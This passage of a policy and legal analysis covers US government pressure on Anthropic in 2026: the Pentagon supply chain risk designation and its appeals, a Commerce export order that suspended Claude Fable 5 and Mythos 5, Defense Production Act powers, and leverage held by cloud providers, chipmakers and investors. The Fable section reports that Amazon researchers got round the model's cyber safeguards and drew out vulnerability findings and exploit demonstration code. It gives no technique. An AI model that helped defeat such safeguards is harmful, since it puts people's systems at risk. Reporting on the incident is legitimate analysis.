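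Some of the government's claims did not hold up in the litigation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to the use of Claude in the operation the executive had asked about. The government then relied on the risk that a future version of Claude could be "poisoned".

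That risk is real but not specific to Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested every version before deployment, and the Pentagon decided when to install it. The remaining argument was distrust of Anthropic itself. The company's refusal of a contract term gives some reason to expect future disagreements, but much less reason to expect secret sabotage, especially since it had offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude.

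The concern about contractors is stronger. Judge Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded companies, but the rule she quoted exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which could leave a gap for some uses of Claude. The government might have closed that gap with a contract clause covering Claude in Pentagon systems. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump addressed the problem of updates more broadly in June, barring all vendors from making unapproved changes that disable, degrade or modify models that troops depend on. A rule like that addresses the danger without singling out a lab that has criticised the government.

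### What counts as "manipulating" a product

Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It defines supply chain risk more broadly than the older section 3252, referring to "any person" rather than an adversary. It covers the risk that this person will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Most of the case depended on whether "manipulate" implies bad intent.

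The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. They gave more weight to keeping courts out of the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war. From then on, contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts but could use it in other work, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

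On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, recounts in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to behave in a certain way, and denies a function when the model will not do what the Pentagon wants. Anthropic's motives, which the majority assumed were noble, made no difference.

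Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. It also said that Hegseth did not have to study every contractor's use of Claude before choosing what it called "a clean break".

In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson read the same list differently. Sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions are hostile acts, so she thought "otherwise manipulate" must also refer to subversive and deceptive acts. She also relied on the law's history, which concerned hostile states. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

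Each reading has some merit. A radio that its maker can switch off in battle is dangerous whatever the maker's motives, and "extract data", a phrase that section 3252 does not contain, need not involve malice either. But the majority's definitions cover a lot of ordinary business. For example, a printer company that designs its machines not to copy banknotes also controls a product and declines to allow a function. The secretary would still have to find that this endangered national security, but courts give him wide latitude on that. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

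The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The judges concluded that an earlier hearing would have changed nothing, because Anthropic had received the supporting documents on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. They rejected the First Amendment claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

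Judge Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about motive. The two courts reviewed different decisions under different statutes, though both decisions came from the same dispute in the same week, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252. In the ultimatum of 24 February, Hegseth tied the designation directly to the contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit. The posts support Judge Lin, because a buyer that only wanted a different supplier had no need to forbid the old one to trade with anyone else or to denounce its ideology. The refusal probably prompted the penalty, and anger at Anthropic's public stance probably helps explain how broad it was.

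Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant a rehearing. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favored the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to step in, but not how often it declines to do so.

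### What the pressure cost and what it changed

Anthropic told Judge Lin that if all the measures took full effect, it would lose between 50 and 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the total cost at several billion dollars in 2026. The company made this forecast to persuade a judge, but the government did not rebut it. The $200 million Pentagon agreement itself was a small part of Anthropic's business. Spread evenly over two years, it comes to $25 million a quarter, or about 0.2 percent of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

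Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. The government cited this growth as evidence that the company had suffered little. Judge Lin gave that argument little weight because her injunction had been protecting Anthropic since March. But the injunction did not cover the section 4713 designation, which remained in force throughout. A lab can evidently grow very quickly while shut out of Pentagon work, though nobody knows whether Anthropic could have done so if its cloud companies had obeyed Hegseth's post.

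The designation also burdened the Pentagon, and one official admitted to Axios that removing Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass". In February, Claude had been the only model on the Pentagon's classified systems. By September, however, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said that about 90 percent of its classified AI workload had moved to other suppliers, according to Constantin. Anthropic therefore had little leverage over the military, apart from officials' wish to use Mythos.

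Anthropic did not give in. Judge Lin found in August that its terms for military work had contained both limits "at all times", and in October the company was still fighting the designation that those limits had led to. Holding out was easier because the Pentagon provided little of its revenue, the largest cloud companies kept serving it, and a court blocked the most dangerous order within a month. A smaller lab that depended on government contracts would have had a harder choice.

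Hegseth still got much of what he wanted from the rest of the industry, since other labs were ready to supply the military on terms Anthropic had refused. The September ruling strengthened his position with those labs. Judge Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own.

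## Export control orders and compulsory production powers

Anthropic's suppliers and customers could decide how far to go along with the Pentagon's designation. The government can also act on a lab directly. It can use export controls to stop a lab from supplying a model, and it may be able to use the Defense Production Act to make a lab supply one. It threatened Anthropic with the Act and later, in 2026, imposed export controls on the company's newest models.

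### How an export rule can shut down a model

American export law covers software and technical information as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which exports need a licence. It usually publishes rules, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS does not have to invite public comment first. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

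If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign. An Indian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa therefore counts as foreign until they get a green card.

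To obey a ban on foreign nationals using its model, a lab would have to block internet addresses abroad and also know the nationality of every user in the United States. Business customers make this harder, because they build models into their own tools and automated agents, which send requests on behalf of people the lab has never identified. A lab that has to comply the same day may have no safe choice except to switch the model off for everyone.

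Until 2026, the US government had applied export controls in AI almost entirely to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule extending them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, before its main obligations took effect.

### The order of 12 June

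On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests likely to help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection.

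Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, soon found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon promptly reported the findings to Anthropic.

Accounts of how the finding reached the government rest on unnamed sources. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to two people familiar with Amazon, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that other labs' models worried him too. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan,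 2026) reports that another source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios' sources said at least five other companies also called officials on the evening of 11 June and the next morning. Amazon has said publicly only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss those conversations.

Nobody has reported that Jassy asked for a ban. Amazon builds competing models, so it stood to gain from Fable's removal, but it had also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. Security researchers normally tell the developer about a flaw, but telling the Treasury secretary is less usual, and Jassy must have known that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court.

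An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, even one of its own employees, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had shut both models down worldwide, but its older models stayed available.

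David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that Amodei had refused, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks considered any bypass serious if it could help someone operate a cyberweapon, and he denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government.

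Anthropic had already given its own account on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, which turned up minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and complained that the letter gave no specifics. In both accounts, officials wanted Fable fixed or withdrawn, and Anthropic thought the finding too minor to justify a recall. The accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had and how dangerous the bypass was.

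Anthropic has published further tests in which all eight of the other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had also shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask.

The government has published no assessment of its own. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this kind of assessment. Yet Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's account of their view, but it makes the lack of a published government assessment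 harder to explain.

Officials may also have had worries that Amazon's report did not cover. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass, though Semafor could not learn what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the bypass. The Washington Post reported that the NSA pushed for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China. If the Post's account is right, Jassy's call may have prompted a step that some officials already wanted.

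Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but the first talks ended without agreement. On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's, to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable became available again the next day.

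By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to some models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work towards a shared, voluntary industry standard.

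### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Fable's reported abilities gave officials some reason to worry about those services, but that the law firm knew of no precedent for using such grounds against every foreign person in the world.

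A more basic difficulty is that someone who uses a model online never receives the model, because the weights stay on the lab's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

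The government could answer that a foreign lab can partly copy a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers probably shouldn't count as a controlled release just because a lab could use them to copy the model.

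The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He suggests that some answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use regulated hacking tools, which would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. This supports the case for controlling models, but it does not show that a user who asks a model a question has received the model.

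Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary law for challenging federal agencies, so challengers have to make broader arguments like this one. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, leaving little for a judge to block.

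### Safety regulation and coercion

Officials wanted Anthropic to drop limits on its model in the Pentagon dispute, but in June they wanted it to be more careful. Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside testing showed to be unacceptably dangerous. A published rule requiring every lab to fix serious bypasses before selling a model would be ordinary safety regulation, even if it cost the labs a great deal.

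The June order, by contrast, set no standard, so Anthropic could not tell what repair would be enough. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no lab can currently provide. The order also cut off Mythos 5, although a flaw in Fable's safeguards was no reason to distrust the partners who were meant to have that more dangerous version. Officials told Axios they had left other labs alone because no other model had reached Mythos's level. That would be a good reason to treat Anthropic differently, but it fits poorly with the evidence that weaker models could do everything described in Amazon's report.

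Whether this was coercion depends on whether the order left Anthropic worse off than it had a right to be. If Commerce had the authority and honestly believed the danger was grave, it was regulating, however clumsily. If it lacked the authority, it took away business that Anthropic was entitled to and gave it back in return for promises. The legal doubts are serious enough that the order was probably both a safety measure and an act of coercion. The evidence that officials were punishing Anthropic for the Pentagon dispute is weaker, because although Hegseth celebrated the order, it was Commerce that issued it.

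The threat to the rest of the industry was easier to see. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme under which labs could show the government their models up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the scheme. According to Mayer Brown, another developer had already agreed to a government request to release its new models initially to a small group of partners. Even if the testing is worthwhile, a lab that joins the scheme because it fears a letter like Anthropic's is not really volunteering.

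### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs. Its compulsory powers are in Title I. A priority order requires a company to supply the government before other customers with something it already sells. The Pentagon uses such orders regularly, including for software. If a lab were short of computing power, a priority order would require it to serve the Pentagon's requests before anyone else's.

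The president can also require a company to accept and perform a contract, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has barely used it since (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*).

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot be met in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. These conditions fit a material such as copper better than a model such as Claude, because Anthropic can give the Pentagon a copy of Claude without taking one from another customer. The chips that run the model, however, are scarce.

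Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, but no order followed. Three days later, the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the supply chain designation, according to Lawfare. So no judge had to decide what the Act allows.

The government's case would have depended largely on whether it wanted different contract terms or a different model. If it wanted Claude without the two limits on weapons and surveillance, it could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. Under the default rules for priority orders, a company may refuse a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic had kept both limits in its military terms throughout. But the Commerce Department can override that right. Charlie Bullock,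 a lawyer who studies how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side was certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government.

An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Some agencies believe the Act lets them order products a company does not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have needed to state this clearly. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could cite a 2016 case in which a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. That precedent would be useful but not decisive, because the government relied on a much vaguer statute. Anthropic could also argue that training a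 model is a form of expression, a question the Supreme Court has not settled.

Changing the terms might have been nearly enough for the Pentagon, since Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the military asked of Claude. But Claude could still have refused requests because of its training. If it had refused often, officials would have had to make the weaker legal argument.

Refusing a valid order is a crime, so Bullock expected a lab to comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary block, which it might get within days. The government would also have had to explain why it needed to commandeer a product it was threatening to call a security risk.

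### Comparing the two powers

| | Export control letter | Defense Production Act order |
|---|---|---|
| What it can force | The lab stops supplying a model | The lab supplies a model first, and perhaps on different terms |
| Speed | Under five hours from letter to shutdown in June 2026 | Potentially quick for an existing model, slower for a retrained one |
| Legal review | No public comment or sign-off from other departments, and limited grounds for a lawsuit | Required findings, some rights to refuse, and possible court action within days |
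| Breadth | Every foreign national, and in practice every user | Mainly the government's own order, though other customers may have to wait |
| Cost to the government | Allies' trust and some cyber defence | Payment for the work, an unwilling supplier and support in Congress |

The export letter is faster and harder to challenge, but it harms the government's interests if it lasts. Allied organisations lost a tool that they used to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. French and British politicians said the shutdown showed the danger of relying on American AI. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where Europe built its own system, Galileo, partly because Washington could deny it GPS despite their decades-long alliance. This damage, along with the threat to confidence in American AI companies, gave officials a reason to settle quickly.

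Using the Defense Production Act would do the administration more harm in Congress, which has to keep renewing the Act. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning it on American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The administration needs the Act for other purposes. In October it offered up to $150 million under Title III for oil refineries, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

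Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported that the Act's main powers lapsed for several weeks in late 2025 and, as of September 2026, were due to expire again that December. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend them for five years but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That condition might restrain a president less than it seems to, since presidents declare national emergencies fairly often.

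A lab has more to fear from the export letter, even if officials want fewer safety limits. Officials cannot use the letter to order a lab to drop a limit on autonomous weapons, but they could withhold a licence until the lab agreed to drop it. Because the letters are private and need not give detailed reasons, outsiders might never learn what the lab had agreed to in exchange for its licence.

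## Pressure from cloud companies, chipmakers and investors

The Commerce Department needed a formal order to shut down Fable. A company that rents computers to a lab, makes its chips or owns its shares can hurt the lab through an ordinary business decision, such as delaying a delivery, and may never have to explain why. The company might do this for its own reasons or because an official has pressured it. Anthropic is the easiest lab to study because it had to describe its supply contracts when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

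### What the big clouds could withhold

Anthropic amended its IPO filing on 2 November to state the minimum it will pay each of its three main cloud providers, whether or not it uses their machines. The table combines those figures, reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), with the terms of Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's lab xAI.

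| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | Average per year | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Anthropic owes any shortfall below the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Anthropic can leave only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Anthropic can leave over a breach, or cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
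| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Some time in 2029 | About $37 billion at full delivery | Either side can give 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic's terms with the three big cloud companies mostly stop it from leaving. A cloud company that wanted to drop a customer would first look at its rights to suspend service. Amazon's standard customer agreement has let it close an account immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", which is broad enough to cover requests with no legal basis. A customer of Anthropic's size can negotiate better terms.

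A cloud company would attract less attention by delivering computing capacity late than by closing a lab's account. Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the processors it rents from other companies were behind schedule. Such delays are common enough that a lab would struggle to prove one was deliberate. Anthropic has the right to cancel undelivered capacity, which would save it money but still leave it short of machines.

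The contracts also put pressure on Anthropic when nobody is threatening it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a further amendment on 10 November put the total Anthropic owes all its suppliers at $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion, or nearly $6 billion a month, due in the 12 months after September. Rijo reports that Anthropic has also warned investors that AI may soon be speeding up its research enough to meet a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules delayed a new model, Anthropic would still have to make the payments. Anthropic accepted these contracts freely, so billing it is not coercion, but a lab that has to find $6 billion a month is less able to afford losing customers when someone does threaten it.

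### Why a cloud company might refuse to help

A cloud company that cut off Anthropic would lose a great deal. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19 percent of all the cloud services that Amazon's customers had ordered but not yet received at the end of September. Anthropic is also the largest user of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates that Amazon's stake in the lab is worth $135–160 billion, based on a valuation of $965 billion. If dropping Anthropic cut the stake's value by only a tenth, Amazon would lose at least $13.5 billion.

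The Pentagon's main cloud contract, signed in 2022, had a ceiling of $9 billion over several years, shared among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. So M, in the inequality used to explain when banks give in, is larger for Amazon than anything it could lose from that contract. Officials who wanted Amazon to act against Anthropic would need to threaten something else.

Federal officials could also threaten Amazon in other ways. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been suing it as a monopolist since 2023, tariffs affect much of what it sells, and its satellites need federal licences. In April 2025 a news report said that Amazon would show shoppers how much tariffs added to its prices. The White House called this "a hostile and political act". Amazon said the same day that it had only considered the idea for one part of its site and would not go ahead. The episode shows that Amazon listens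 to the White House, but Amazon lost almost nothing by giving in, so it does not show that Amazon would give up its largest AI customer.

Google is open to similar pressure. In November 2024, after a judge had found that Google illegally monopolised online search, the US Justice Department asked the court to make the company sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped that request in March 2025, partly because Anthropic had warned that a forced sale would harm it. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to pressure Anthropic. But an official who wanted to could do so through an antitrust case against its investor, without mentioning AI safety.

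Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when its dispute with the Pentagon came up at a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). Amazon nevertheless kept selling Claude for work unrelated to defence. Three months later, Jassy told officials about the flaw in Fable's safeguards. A lab that depends on a large cloud company can probably expect the company to protect the revenue it earns from the lab, but not to use up political favours on the lab's behalf.

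### The Colossus lease

Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would take over all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. xAI had built it to train its Grok model. Elon Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). But xAI had moved its own training to a newer site, and SpaceX wanted a large customer to show investors before it sold shares to the public.

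Press reports described Anthropic's Colossus lease as a three-year deal at $1.25 billion a month. In late May, Musk wrote that it was a 180-day lease that either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the machines back if computing power became "super tight", according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

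According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX's June prospectus described a deal with payments until May 2029, which either side could end by giving 90 days' notice after the first three months. The earliest exit would therefore come after about 180 days, which may be what Musk meant. By June the deal also covered part of a second site, bringing the total to about 325,000 processors.

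The companies then enlarged the deal. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered everything, which it expected to do in December. The 90-day right remained, but neither side could use it on the first contract before January 2027 or on the second before March. Anthropic could therefore lose the first block of machines by April and the rest by the end of May.

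That would be a serious loss. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its total bill for compute and infrastructure, but did not name the seller. SpaceX reported that one unnamed customer paid it about $5.0 billion in the same quarter, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. If both figures refer to the same payments, nearly all of Anthropic's short-term compute came from SpaceX, whose owner also runs a competing lab. This was probably less than half of Anthropic's total capacity, because short-term compute costs much more per unit.

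Musk also wrote that SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity, but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if their AI caused harm. The press release contained no such condition, and Roytburg could not establish whether the contract did. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

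From early 2027, SpaceX will be able to leave on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, so the condition, if the contract does include it, would mainly let Musk act sooner. A supplier could use such a condition against a lab for being too careful as easily as for being careless, because people disagree about which does more harm. Musk has called Anthropic "misanthropic", and his own lab agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems.

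SpaceX may have less to lose than Amazon from dropping Anthropic, even though the unnamed customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. SpaceX told American securities regulators in June that its computing capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because AI computing capacity was so scarce. It would then lose only the difference between Anthropic's rent and the next tenant's. If the next tenant paid 10 percent less, SpaceX would lose $310 million a month rather than the full $3.1 billion. SpaceX had a reason to play down its dependence on one customer, since it was explaining why it had not published the contracts, but the shortage made its claim plausible.

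The government has a lot of leverage over SpaceX, which earns money from military and NASA launches and needs federal permission to launch rockets. Hegseth's February ban on military contractors dealing with Anthropic would also have covered SpaceX if he had been able to enforce it. But the government depends on SpaceX too. When Trump and Musk fell out in June 2025, Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts, but officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts reportedly found that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them.

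### Chipmakers

Nvidia sells most of its processors to cloud companies and other data-centre owners. When it can't fill every order, it decides which customers to supply first. In 2024 Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told analysts that he and Elon Musk had begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more processors over dinner. At the time, American antitrust officials were reportedly looking into whether Nvidia penalised customers who bought rival chips. Nvidia said it won business on merit.

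Nvidia would find it hard to use its control of chip supply against one lab. It ships processors to Microsoft without controlling which of Microsoft's customers will use them, and Microsoft could cover one customer's shortfall with machines meant for another. A small cloud company that serves mainly one lab would be an easier target, and so would a lab that buys its own chips. In both cases, the lab would first notice the effect in its next data centre.

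Nvidia has had its own quarrel with Anthropic over chip sales to China. Anthropic wants tighter limits on them, which would reduce Nvidia's market. In May 2025, after Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". The disagreement evidently didn't stop them from doing business, since Nvidia committed up to $10 billion to Anthropic six months later.

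A lab can reduce Nvidia's power over it by using other chips, as Anthropic does with Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. But this makes the lab more dependent on Amazon and Google, and doesn't protect it against problems at TSMC, which makes all three companies' advanced chips.

The US government's strongest leverage over Nvidia is its power to license sales to China. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to meet earlier export rules. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. That August, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. In December Trump said he would allow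 sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent share.

The legal basis for the August deal was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute says the government may not charge a fee for a licence application. But Nvidia had good reason not to sue, since the officials it would have sued also decided which chips it could sell. Those officials could also ask Nvidia to delay deliveries to a lab they disliked, though nobody has reported such a request. If they did, Nvidia would have to weigh a few months' orders from one group of customers against access to China, which provided about 13 percent of its revenue in the year to January 2025.

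The government also has a stake in Intel. On 7 August 2025, Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past investments in China. Fifteen days later, Intel announced that the government would take a stake of almost 10 percent in exchange for $8.9 billion, most of it subsidies that Congress had already funded. Tan remained chief executive. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it has less formal power over Intel than a stake of that size would normally give it.

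Washington's stake in Intel gives it little leverage over AI labs today, because Intel makes few of the processors that train frontier models. Intel matters more as a future alternative to TSMC for making and packaging chips, the most concentrated part of the supply chain. If labs come to rely on it, the government will be a large shareholder in one of their few alternative suppliers.

### Investors, lenders and shareholders

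An investor can put pressure on a lab by promising money in stages. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic but paid only $10 billion immediately, with the other $30 billion dependent on milestones. Anthropic announced a similar arrangement with Amazon that month, for $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, tied to commercial milestones. Delaying a model for safety reasons could make such a milestone harder to reach, even if the investor had no view on safety.

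Anthropic can do without further investment for now. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in late October. Even with no revenue, that would cover nearly two years of payments to suppliers at next year's rate. A threat to withhold $20 billion would have given an investor far more influence in early 2025, when Anthropic spent about two dollars on compute for each dollar it earned.

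Lenders may become more important than investors. In a deal reported in June, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were raising about $36 billion for a separate company that would buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom, which helps design the chips, would protect the safest loans against a fall in the chips' value. Lenders in such a deal care mostly about whether the lab will pay its rent. If a dispute with the government made them less sure of that and they charged one percentage point more, the extra interest would be about $360 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford.

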